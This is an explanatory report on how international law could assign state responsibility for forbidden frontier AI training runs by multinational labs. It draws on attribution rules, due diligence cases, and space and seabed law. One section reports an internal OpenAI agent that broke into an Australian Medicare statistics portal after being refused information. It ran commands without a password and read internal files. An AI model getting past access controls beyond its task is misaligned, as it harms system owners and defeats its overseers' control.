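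The nuclear record also gives reason for caution. Baker found that inspections designed for declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones, most notably in Iraq before 1991. States then gave inspectors wider access, and he knows of no major failure under the stronger system.

The limits would also need frequent revision. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the 1997 inspection rules for chemical weapons still largely work, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. An agreement could put its threshold in an annex that the parties amend by vote, but a state that lost the vote would be bound by a limit it had opposed.

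### Control from a distance

Arms-control treaties can tie obligations to a location because someone has to be near the reactor, centrifuge or chemical plant to run it, but a cloud company can run machines in Johor from an office in Seattle.

If the United States can give orders to that company, the data center could arguably be a "place under its control". Under the International Law Commission's reading it is not, because American officials do not govern the site. A broader reading would face the same objections as the idea that the United States is responsible for every training run on American chips.

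The Non-Proliferation Treaty's wording is more promising because it refers to activities "carried out under [a state's] control anywhere", not just to places. It could cover a run that a government directed remotely. A company's run is different because the company's control is not the state's. For private labs, the useful part of the draft clause is the ban on directing, paying for or supplying a run, which applies to people and companies in Seattle whatever the legal status of the building in Johor.

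That ban still depends on finding out who gives the orders. A chemical company would have to build a plant to move its operations to another country, but an AI lab can transfer the authority to start a training run from Seattle to Singapore by changing who has the password. An inspector at the data center in Johor would see no change.

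## When a company's forbidden training run counts as a breach by the state

When a company completes a training run that an agreement forbids, its home state may have broken its promise because international law treats the company's act as the state's own, which lawyers call attribution. Or the company may have acted privately, and the state may have failed in a duty to stop it. A state can often defend itself by showing that it tried to prevent the run if the company acted privately, but not if the run is attributed to the state.

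The standard rules on attribution are in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The UN General Assembly took note of them that December. States have never turned them into a treaty, but international judges treat many of them as customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states.

### When the law treats the run as the state's own act

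What a private company does is normally not an act of any state. Five of the 2001 articles matter most for exceptions:

| Article | When the state is responsible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | One of its organs acts, such as a ministry, a court or the army | A defense ministry's own laboratory trains the model |
| 5 | Its law gives a private body some governmental power, and the body uses that power | A company licenses training runs on the state's behalf and approves a forbidden one |
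| 8 | A person or group acts on its instructions, or under its direction or control | Officials tell a lab to carry out the run |
| 11 | It acknowledges and adopts private conduct as its own | A government takes over the finished model and defends the run as national policy |
| 16 | It knowingly helps another state commit a wrongful act that would also be wrongful for the helper | A government supplies power for a run that another government is carrying out |

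Google and Alibaba are not state organs under Article 4, but the officials who regulate them are. If a ministry approves a forbidden run, the approval is the state's own act, whoever trains the model. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bars parties from "permitting" such runs, so a signed license would be enough to prove a breach.

The International Law Commission illustrates Article 5 with private firms that guard prisoners and airlines that carry out immigration checks. Training a model is not a governmental power of that kind. A law that required cloud providers to check their customers would be a closer case, because a provider that allowed a forbidden training run might be using power the state had given it. The state could answer that banks also check their customers, and nobody treats a bank's mistakes as acts of the government. That answer would be weaker if the law let providers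 decide who may train.

The best-known example of Article 11 is the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice did not treat the militants' attack on November 4, 1979 as Iran's act. On November 17, Ayatollah Khomeini declared that the hostages would stay until the United States handed over the former shah, and the court attributed the continuing occupation to Iran. A president who merely congratulated a company on a forbidden model would probably not have adopted the training run, but one who ordered the army to keep and use the model's weights would come much closer to adopting it.

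Article 16 covers help given to another state, not to a private company. It also applies only if the helping state is bound by the same obligation, so a state outside the agreement could knowingly host another government's forbidden training run without being responsible under the article.

### Effective control and overall control

Most disputes about a frontier lab would depend on the meaning of "control" in Article 8. In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. In its 1986 judgment, the International Court of Justice found that this support did not make the contras' abuses acts of the United States. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. The court still held the United States responsible for its own conduct, including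 arming the contras and laying mines in Nicaraguan waters.

The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal adopted a looser test in 1999 in the appeal of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, where it had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was an international conflict. For an organized armed group, the appeal judges required only "overall control", meaning that a state finances or equips the group and also helps to plan its military activity. They did not require proof that the state had ordered each operation. For individuals and unorganized groups, they still looked for specific instructions from the state or its public approval afterwards.

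In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the International Court of Justice kept effective control as the test for state responsibility. Serbia had paid and armed the Bosnian Serb forces that committed genocide at Srebrenica in 1995, but the judges found no proof that it had instructed or directed the massacre. They rejected the looser test of overall control because they thought it stretched the connection between a state and the conduct attributed to it too far.

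For a frontier lab, effective control would require evidence that officials directed the particular training run. Overall control might require only that they paid for the lab's program and helped to plan it. However, the 1999 judges were writing about armed groups, and it is unclear whether their overall control test applies to a company.

States can write their own rule for when a company's conduct counts as theirs, as Article 55 of the 2001 articles on state responsibility allows. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states are responsible for their national activities in space even when private companies carry them out. An AI agreement with the same rule would not need either test of whether the state controlled the company, although it would still have to define which activities are national.

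### American and Chinese labs under the two tests

State ownership or general control of a company is not enough to attribute its conduct to the state, according to *State responsibility for acts of SOEs* (state-owned enterprises), from the Berne Union, an association of export-credit and investment insurers. The state must have directed or controlled the specific operation, and the company's conduct must have been an integral part of that operation. The International Law Commission cites disputes over property that Iranian state companies seized. Tribunals attributed a seizure to Iran when it had used its control of the company to seize the property, but not when ownership was the only evidence.

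In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Buying access to a model does not give the buyer control over how the seller trains the next one. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use of Claude, and the Pentagon responded by labeling the company a supply-chain risk. It is hard to describe a lab as under its customer's control when it can refuse that customer. A contract that required the lab to train a new model above the agreed limit would be different, because the contract itself would be the state's instruction.

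Security clearances are weaker evidence of state control, because they let a government decide which employees may see its secrets but not what their employer trains. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives reserve officers, including one from OpenAI and one from Meta. Their acts as officers count as acts of the United States, but their decisions as company managers do not unless they are carrying out the army's orders.

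Chinese labs often have closer formal ties to the state. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received a seat on its board. Funds belonging to several Chinese cities invested in Z.ai in 2025. Many private companies also have Communist Party committees. A complaining state would have to show that officials used one of these channels to order the run. If the order came from the party, China might object that the party is not a state organ, but whether it is one depends on its actual role as well as its formal status.

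| Tie to the state | Effective control | Overall control, if it applies to companies |
|---|---|---|
| Contract to use an existing model | No | No |
| Security clearances for staff | No | No |
| Public funding or a minority stake | No | No, without a role in planning |
| Public funding, and officials who help to plan the lab's program | Only if they directed the run | Probably |
| Contract that requires the forbidden run | Yes | Yes |
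| Board seat through which officials ordered the run | Yes, if the board obeyed | Yes |

On the public evidence, neither test would make an ordinary commercial run by Google or Alibaba an act of its home state. China's order to cancel Meta's purchase of Manus shows that Beijing can stop a company, but not that it manages one. That power matters much more when a state is accused of failing to prevent a run.

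### What the state knew, could do and did

A state that must prevent private conduct usually has a duty of due diligence. The International Law Commission notes that lawyers usually read such duties as requiring every reasonable effort, without a guarantee of success. Drafters who want a guarantee should say so explicitly. Under Article 14 of the Commission's articles on state responsibility, the breach occurs only when the forbidden event does, so a state that neglects its inspectors has not yet broken a duty to prevent training if no company has crossed the limit.

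What a state knew was central to the *Corfu Channel* case. In October 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and dozens of sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania watched the strait closely, would have noticed anyone laying mines there, and should have warned the ships.

The judges did not presume that a state knows everything that happens on its territory, but they accepted indirect evidence of knowledge because a victim can rarely investigate inside another state. Such evidence would easily prove that a government knew about a 5-gigawatt data center, but it would be much less useful for proving that the government knew what the chips were computing.

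*Pulp Mills* (2010) is closer to the case of a multinational lab. Botnia, a Finnish company, built a mill in Uruguay on the river that forms the border with Argentina. Argentina sued Uruguay, the host state, not Finland. According to the judgment, due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules and enforce them vigilantly, which includes monitoring private operators. The judges found that Uruguay had breached its duty to inform Argentina before authorizing the work, but found no proof that it had breached its duty to prevent pollution. If an AI agreement required states to report large training runs in advance, other members would have a similar claim, and one that was easy to prove, against a state that failed to report.

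A state's failure to use its influence can also be a breach. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the judges found that Serbia had not committed genocide but had failed to prevent it. Serbia had strong influence over the Bosnian Serb forces, knew of the serious risk and did nothing. The money and weapons it gave them did not prove effective control, but they helped to prove that Serbia could have tried to stop the killing. Serbia was responsible whether or not the attempt would have succeeded.

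The judges limited that reasoning to the Genocide Convention, but it is a useful model. If the United States had promised to prevent frontier training by American companies abroad, it could not excuse doing nothing by arguing that a company would have found chips elsewhere.

### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures on public health spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent was an internal version without the usual public safeguards and that its task was to research medical spending. After the portal refused it some information, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read internal files and settings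 and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. On September 10, 83 days after the break-in, it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff there first saw the message about 36 hours later.

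Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the break-in at a press conference in New York on September 24, where he named "an OpenAI agent" and announced a forensic investigation (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). He had already complained by phone to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A few days later, he left it to OpenAI to explain why the breaches had occurred, according to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026). He reportedly criticized OpenAI rather than the United States.

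Holding the company legally responsible has proved difficult. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the government was examining who is responsible when an agent goes beyond its developer's aims, according to *Albanese Ungkap Agen AI OpenAI Akses Portal Medicare Australia Tanpa Izin* (2026), an Indonesian article based on The Guardian's reporting. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported that by November the federal police had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation. Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, an Associated Press report, said it was unclear whether the agent's entry had broken any Australian law.

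On November 10, Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator with power to penalize frontier companies that operate in Australia. His government also accepted a recommendation to consider a new "failure to prevent" offense, which would apply to a company that did not take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm. The offense resembles a state's duty of due diligence, except that the duty would fall on the developer rather than its home state.

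A claim against the United States would have been weak. Nothing suggests that American officials told OpenAI to enter the portal, and OpenAI's agents had also broken into American government sites. To show that the United States had failed to prevent the entry, Australia would have needed evidence that American officials knew or should have known of the danger. An agreement that required members to monitor their labs and report incidents would have given Australia a better case, because it could then have asked Washington as well as OpenAI about the 83 days.

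### Who holds the evidence

A tribunal can know which state is responsible for a company's conduct without knowing which company ran the model. In the Australian case, the company identified itself. A company that had deliberately broken an agreement would have reasons not to, and its records would be spread among several governments.

| State in the five-state case | Evidence within its reach | What could hide the responsible party |
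|---|---|---|
| A, where the company is registered | Company register, accounts, local staff | A company that signs the contracts but does none of the work |
| B, where the parent has its headquarters | Board minutes, budgets, managers' messages | Oral orders, or records on foreign servers |
| C, where the data center is | Power use, chip imports, the machines | Tenants that erase the logs before inspectors arrive |
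| D, where the cloud provider is based | Customer's name, payments, chip-hours, logins | Resellers, shared accounts, or a run split among providers |
| E, where some staff work | Employment contracts, laptops, witnesses | Staff who work for one company in a group but take orders from another |

None of these governments could prove the case alone. D might find that someone started a run of 4 × 10²⁵ operations from a particular account. A message in B might show that a manager wanted a new model. Investigators would need both records, and probably a witness, to connect the manager to the run. An AI agent might also have started the run from an employee's account without any employee choosing it. That would not necessarily excuse the company, but it could make it harder to prove that anyone knowingly took part.

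A state accused of a breach may also hold the best evidence against itself. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, Bosnia asked for the full minutes of Serbia's defense council, parts of which Serbia had blacked out. The International Court of Justice did not order Serbia to produce them, and it required fully conclusive evidence because the charge was so serious. Inferences like those the judges drew in *Corfu Channel* would not make up for missing evidence if a data center's tenant, rather than the state, had controlled the software.

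An AI agreement could reduce this problem by requiring members to keep and share records and allowing a tribunal to count a refusal against the refusing state. The rule would have to cover every state in the chain, because C cannot hand over D's billing records.

### The five-state case, state by state

Suppose a company is spread over five states, A to E, which have all joined an agreement with the clause drafted above for frontier AI and a limit of 10²⁵ operations. The parent's managers in B order a training run. A subsidiary registered in A rents 20,000 H100 chips in C from a provider headquartered in D, and engineers in A, B and E work on the run remotely. At 40 percent of full speed, the chips cross the limit on the fifteenth day. The run ends on the sixtieth day, after about 4 × 10²⁵ operations.

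No government ordered, paid for or adopted the run, so it is not an act of any of the five states under Articles 4, 5, 8 or 11. Article 16 does not apply either, because no state helped another commit a breach. Each state's responsibility therefore depends on its own duty to prevent the run.

| State | What it knew | What it could do | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing, because it never asked | Demand reports, fine the company, question local staff | Banned such runs but appointed no regulator | In breach: it had a rule but made no effort to enforce it |
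| B | The parent had filed its plan two months earlier | Order the managers to stop | Never replied | In breach: it knew in advance and had the most direct power to act |
| C | The customer's name and the site's power use | Inspect the site, cut the power | Checked the customer and inspected on day 10, finding nothing unusual | Not in breach, if the duty is to make reasonable efforts |
| D | Its provider reported the run on day 15 | Order the provider to cut off the customer | Left the report unread until the run was over | In breach: prompt action could have stopped most of the run |
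| E | Nothing, and it had no warning | Question staff, search their laptops | Made such work a crime and checked local labs | Not in breach, but it must now investigate |

A might object that it had little power over a subsidiary that took its orders from B. That could reduce what the duty required, but A could at least have asked the company and its local staff what they were doing. After *Bosnia v. Serbia*, arguing that the company would have ignored A would probably not help A.

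Careless drafting would harm C, the host state, the most. The clause requires each party to "prohibit and prevent" forbidden runs on its territory. If a tribunal read "prevent" as a guarantee, C would be in breach even though it did everything a host could reasonably do. The drafters could instead require each party to take all reasonable measures, with inspections and customer checks as the minimum.

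A different set of facts could change the answer for each state:

- If B's government had ordered the run through a contract, the run would be B's own act under Article 8. C and D would be responsible under Article 16 only if they had helped B's government knowing what it was doing.
- If the clause had copied the Chemical Weapons Convention without its additional rule on companies abroad, B would still have had to stop its managers from directing the run, because they were on its territory. A's duty would have covered its local staff but not the subsidiary's rental of chips in C.
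- If only B had joined the agreement, B would still be in breach, and the other four would have broken no promise.
- If only C had joined, nobody would be in breach on these facts. C would have kept its promise, and the company would still have the model.

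## Ways to divide the duty among several states

The draft clause gave all five governments in the five-state case a duty to act. An agreement could instead put the duty on only some of them, or make them share the bill. Its drafters have five main options:

- **Host rule:** only the state where the machines stand has to stop a forbidden run.
- **Parent rule:** only the state where the company's ultimate parent has its headquarters has to stop it.
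- **Every-link rule:** each state with a link to the run has its own duty. The draft clause works this way.
- **Designation rule:** the linked states choose one of their number for each company and enter the choice in a public register.
- **Joint-liability rule:** if a forbidden run goes ahead, the other members can demand the whole penalty from any linked state, whether or not it was at fault.

Governments already have decades of experience with versions of the last three, in space and on the seabed.

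### Launching states and the "appropriate" state

In the 1960s the Soviet Union wanted only governments to operate in space, while the United States wanted to allow companies. They compromised in Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires companies to have "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party".

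The treaty does not define "appropriate", so more than one state can claim to be the appropriate one. Rocket Lab, for example, has its headquarters in California and launches many of its rockets from New Zealand, and the United States and New Zealand both license those launches. The overlap does little harm because the two governments cooperate. The missing definition would matter more if each government could say that the other was the appropriate state.

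Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes a state liable for damage caused by a space object if it launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or the facility. If Japan's space agency bought a Rocket Lab launch, Japan and New Zealand would both be launching states, and the United States probably would be too. A similar list for AI would include the home states of the cloud provider, the company that trains the model and the customer that pays for the training run, as well as the state where the data center is located.

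Under a 1972 convention on liability for space objects, a victim of damage on the ground does not have to prove fault and can collect the whole sum from any one launching state. That state can then claim shares from the others. It remains a launching state even if the owner later sells the satellite abroad, so a company cannot end that state's liability by moving.

Governments have hardly used this system. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over Canada, and the Soviet Union later paid 3 million Canadian dollars. It was the only launching state, so there was no other state to share the payment.

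Joint liability for AI would also need a different trigger. A falling satellite leaves wreckage that someone must pay to clean up, but a forbidden training run may harm nobody until someone uses the model. The agreement would need a fixed penalty for each run, or a shared duty to get the weights deleted.

Space law also has a designation rule. When several states launch an object together, a 1975 convention requires them to choose one among them to register it. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, that state keeps jurisdiction and control over the object in space, though the other launching states can also be liable for it.

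### Two sponsors for a seabed mine

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea treats minerals on the seabed beyond national waters as the common heritage of humankind. A company that wants to explore for them needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority (ISA) and sponsorship from the member state whose nationality it has. If another member state or its nationals effectively control the company, that state must sponsor it too.

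On paper, this solves the problem of the foreign-owned subsidiary, but the ISA has not applied it that way. It has accepted that a state controls a company registered there and subject to its laws, so no second sponsor is needed. Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, is the only sponsor of Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a wholly owned subsidiary of the Canadian corporation The Metals Company, according to Roland Holst (2023). Tonga alone sponsors a sister company, Tonga Offshore Mining.

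An ISA working group has debated the right test of control for years without settling it. In July 2026 the Netherlands suggested having a standard ready before the ISA considers any plan for commercial mining, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). As of March, members had also not agreed whether parent companies should have to accept liability in writing.

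In 2010 Nauru raised the question of how much a state sponsoring seabed mining might owe, telling the International Seabed Authority (ISA) that a small developing state could not afford the cost of a serious accident. The ISA asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a group of judges within the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), for an advisory opinion.

ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011) explains that "responsibility" in the relevant articles means a duty to act, while "liability" means the consequences of failing in that duty. A sponsoring state that has taken the necessary measures does not have to pay for damage its company causes. If several sponsoring states are liable, they are liable jointly. An AI agreement that called states "responsible" without defining the word could leave a host state unsure whether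 it had promised inspections or compensation.

The judges also warned against sponsors "of convenience". A company based in a rich country might set up a subsidiary in a poorer one, hoping for looser supervision, so the judges held that rich and poor sponsors generally owe the same care. But an equal legal duty does not give Nauru the inspectors or ships to supervise a mine thousands of kilometers away.

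### The Metals Company's American permit

In 2025 the ISA still had no rules for commercial mining. That March, The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary, TMC USA, would seek permission to mine under a 1980 American law. Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) explains that the United States has never joined the convention and claims the right to license its citizens to mine as a freedom of the high seas. In April President Trump ordered federal agencies to help such projects. The ISA's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, had already warned that any unilateral mining would violate international law.

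The company was able to stay in the ISA system because its subsidiary NORI kept its contract. Another subsidiary, TMC USA, meanwhile applied outside the treaty for some of the same seabed.

The ISA's council opened an inquiry into whether its contractors had broken their obligations, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). NORI and its Tongan sister company sued, complaining that the ISA had singled them out without notice or reasons. On July 18, 2026, the Seabed Disputes Chamber ordered the ISA to give them the information they had requested, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026). The judges have not yet decided the case itself.

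Two days later the council extended NORI's exploration contract by five years, according to the Pacific news service PINA (2026). Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the ISA had found that NORI met all the criteria for renewal. Many members considered the inquiry a separate matter. Greenpeace International (2026) complains that the inquiry has no clear deadline.

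In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) found in April 2026 that TMC USA's main application, which covers both exploration and mining, contained all the required information. More than 1,600 public comments followed. On November 3 NOAA postponed its decision on certifying the application to mid-December, according to The Metals Company's *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026). Even if NOAA certifies the application, the company will still need a permit, which it expects to receive before it starts testing its collection system at sea in late 2027. Conservation groups sued in September over the certification of another of the company's applications, as the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) reports.

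The convention may still constrain the company through other members. Article 139 requires each member to ensure that its own companies, and foreign companies that it or its nationals effectively control, follow the rules. *Are UNCLOS States Parties Ready to Meet their Obligation to Ensure* (2026), a blog post from the Norwegian university UiT, argues that Canada must therefore restrain TMC USA if its Canadian parent effectively controls it.

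The American applicants also lack ships and equipment of their own. UiT's post lists 18 member states whose companies, universities or ships have links to the applicants. The Metals Company plans to mine with the Hidden Gem, a ship registered in Malta and supplied by Allseas, which has links to Switzerland and the Netherlands. If those three governments forbade the work, the company would need another ship and another partner, even with an American permit.

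This reading of Article 139 is only an argument so far. No tribunal has decided what "effective control" means between a parent and its subsidiary, and most members have not begun to write the duty into their own laws, according to the same post. Antsygina's *The ISA's Proposed Advisory Opinion and the Obligations of State Parties* describes how the ISA has considered asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber for a new opinion on unilateral mining.

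For frontier AI, the case is strong evidence against relying on one willing state per company, because a company can look for another state outside the agreement. It is weaker evidence that an every-link rule works, since the linked governments have mostly not used it so far.

### Scoring the rules on four cases

The four cases below test whether each rule gives a duty to a state that can use it:

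1. **Foreign-owned lab.** Google's researchers in London design a forbidden run, which Google carries out in the United States. Both states are members.
2. **Rented compute.** Alibaba carries out a forbidden run on rented machines in Malaysia. China and Malaysia are members.
3. **Relocation.** A British company moves its headquarters to Ireland halfway through a forbidden run on its own machines in Britain. Both states are members.
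4. **Outsider.** An American company carries out a forbidden run on its own machines in Norway. The United States is a member and Norway is not.

A rule scores 2 if a member that is well placed to stop the run must do so, 1 if the duty may fall on a member that would struggle to notice or stop it, and 0 if no member has a duty.

| Rule | Foreign-owned lab | Rented compute | Relocation | Outsider | Total |
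|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Parent | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Every link | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Designation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Joint liability | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The host rule fails completely in Norway, and in Malaysia it relies on officials who may not know what the tenant is computing. The parent rule loses a point in the relocation case because Ireland would become responsible for a company whose plans and records it had never seen, while Britain, which had the machines, would no longer have any duty.

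Designating a responsible state for each company works only if the states choose well. If they had picked Britain for Google, the British government could not reach the company's machines in the United States. But a register of designations helps when a company moves. If a company left Britain for Ireland, Britain would stay responsible until Ireland accepted the role.

Which of the first two rules ranks higher depends on which states are outside the agreement. If a Norwegian company trained its model on its own machines in the United States, the host rule would score 2 and the parent rule 0, and their totals would swap. The parent rule still seems better for most companies, because renting machines in a non-member state is easier than moving a headquarters there.

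### What the broad rules cost

The every-link rule and joint liability lead to the same total penalty but would treat host states differently. In the five-state case, C's reasonable efforts were enough under the every-link rule. Under joint liability, the other members could demand the whole penalty from C, which would then have to recover the money from B and D. A cautious government would refuse to host foreign labs, or would first demand a guarantee from the parent state. The guarantee might be useful because it would give the parent state a financial reason to supervise its company.

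An every-link rule, which binds every state connected to a lab, can count the same training run twice. This does no harm under a complete ban, but it matters if an agreement gives each state a quota of large runs, as some might. Suppose Britain and the United States could each allow ten a year. If Google's runs involved staff in London and machines in Virginia, each run would count against both quotas. Ten such runs would use up both, although the negotiators had meant to allow twenty in total.

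The same rule can give one state a veto over another's program. If an agreement allowed licensed frontier runs but required every linked state to approve them, Britain could stop an American run by Google because some of the engineers worked in London. Google could easily get around the veto by removing the London staff from the project. Small host states would then lose researchers, and their veto would have little effect. The drafters could avoid this by letting Britain refuse only the part of the work done in Britain.

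Designating one state creates the opposite problem, because that state can block the others by doing nothing. If only China could act against Alibaba and chose not to, Malaysia would have no duty to cut the power.

A combination would probably work better than any single rule. Each linked state would keep its own duty, while a lead state collected the company's reports and acted first. If the lead state failed to act within a few days, the others would have to use their own powers. Negotiators could require compensation only from states that had failed to make reasonable efforts, as the 2011 opinion does for seabed sponsors.

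### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, an August 2023 paper by Robert Trager, Ben Harack and ten colleagues, proposes a different way to deal with companies that operate across borders. An International AI Organization would certify countries instead of companies, checking whether each country's laws and regulators met an agreed standard. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips.

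The idea comes partly from aviation. The US aviation regulator rates other countries' safety authorities. When it downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States until it restored the rating in 2023. This gave even airlines that had done nothing wrong a reason to press their government for better inspectors.

Certification makes a multinational lab's nationality less important. A company that moved between certified countries would find similar rules, and one that moved to an uncertified country would struggle to get chips. The method works less well against a country that already has enough chips or makes its own.

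The ban on imports would be hard to apply. Customs officers cannot tell whether a designer used an AI model to plan a shoe, and as more companies use AI in ordinary work, the ban could cover almost everything an uncertified country sells. Most countries also could not afford to stop buying American or Chinese goods if either government failed its audit.

No government has set up the organization. The part of the idea that has lasted is chip control, which Belfield made the center of his "NPT for AI" a year later. He argued that chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each type of item on the main nuclear export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

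American chip rules have moved in another direction. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into groups mainly by their relations with the United States. Under the November 2026 rule on rented chips, a country cannot earn an exemption by regulating frontier training well.

### Who gets the credit when a lab stops

A government that gives up a lab may want something in return, such as money or concessions in other talks. The state credited with the restraint need not be the one compensated for the loss.

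One way to divide credit is to ask whose ban would have been enough alone. Suppose Britain and the United States both forbid work on Gemini, and only the American ban would have stopped the training by itself. The United States should then get most of the credit. If Google could have moved the training to whichever country still allowed it, only the two bans together would have stopped it, and the states should share the credit.

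This test favors the states that already have the most power over companies. Britain might reasonably object that it had given up thousands of skilled jobs without receiving credit. Compensation can partly address that objection because it can be divided according to what each state loses. Britain would lose wages, taxes and some influence over the technology, while most of the profits from the next Gemini model would have gone to Alphabet and its shareholders.

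The fund that helps developing countries stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer pays factories for the cost of changing over, but reduces the grant in proportion to any ownership by companies from rich countries. A factory that is 40 percent owned by such a company gets 60 percent of the cost. If an AI fund copied this rule, a host state would get nothing for a wholly foreign-owned lab, although the lab's engineers would still lose their work. A fairer fund would compensate for the wages and taxes lost in the host state, but not for the owner's lost profits.

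The members would also have to prevent two states from claiming the same restraint. When countries trade emission cuts under the Paris climate agreement, the seller must add the amount it sold back to its own emissions. Britain and the United States could likewise agree on how to divide one canceled run between them, so that their reported shares add up to one.

Payments can also encourage the activity they are meant to end. In the 2000s, chemical plants in China and India earned climate credits for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas, and some appear to have made more of it in order to destroy it. A state that expected compensation might invite labs in just before an agreement. Drafters could prevent this by paying only for labs that were there before negotiations began.

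A host may also have a private deal with the company. According to Greenpeace International, NORI will pay Nauru's government if TMC USA mines under an American permit, so Nauru could earn money from mining outside the system in which it is a sponsor. An AI company that was leaving a host's data center for a country outside the agreement could make the host a similar offer. Unless the host had to disclose the payment, it could collect compensation for giving up the lab while still earning money from the lab's work.
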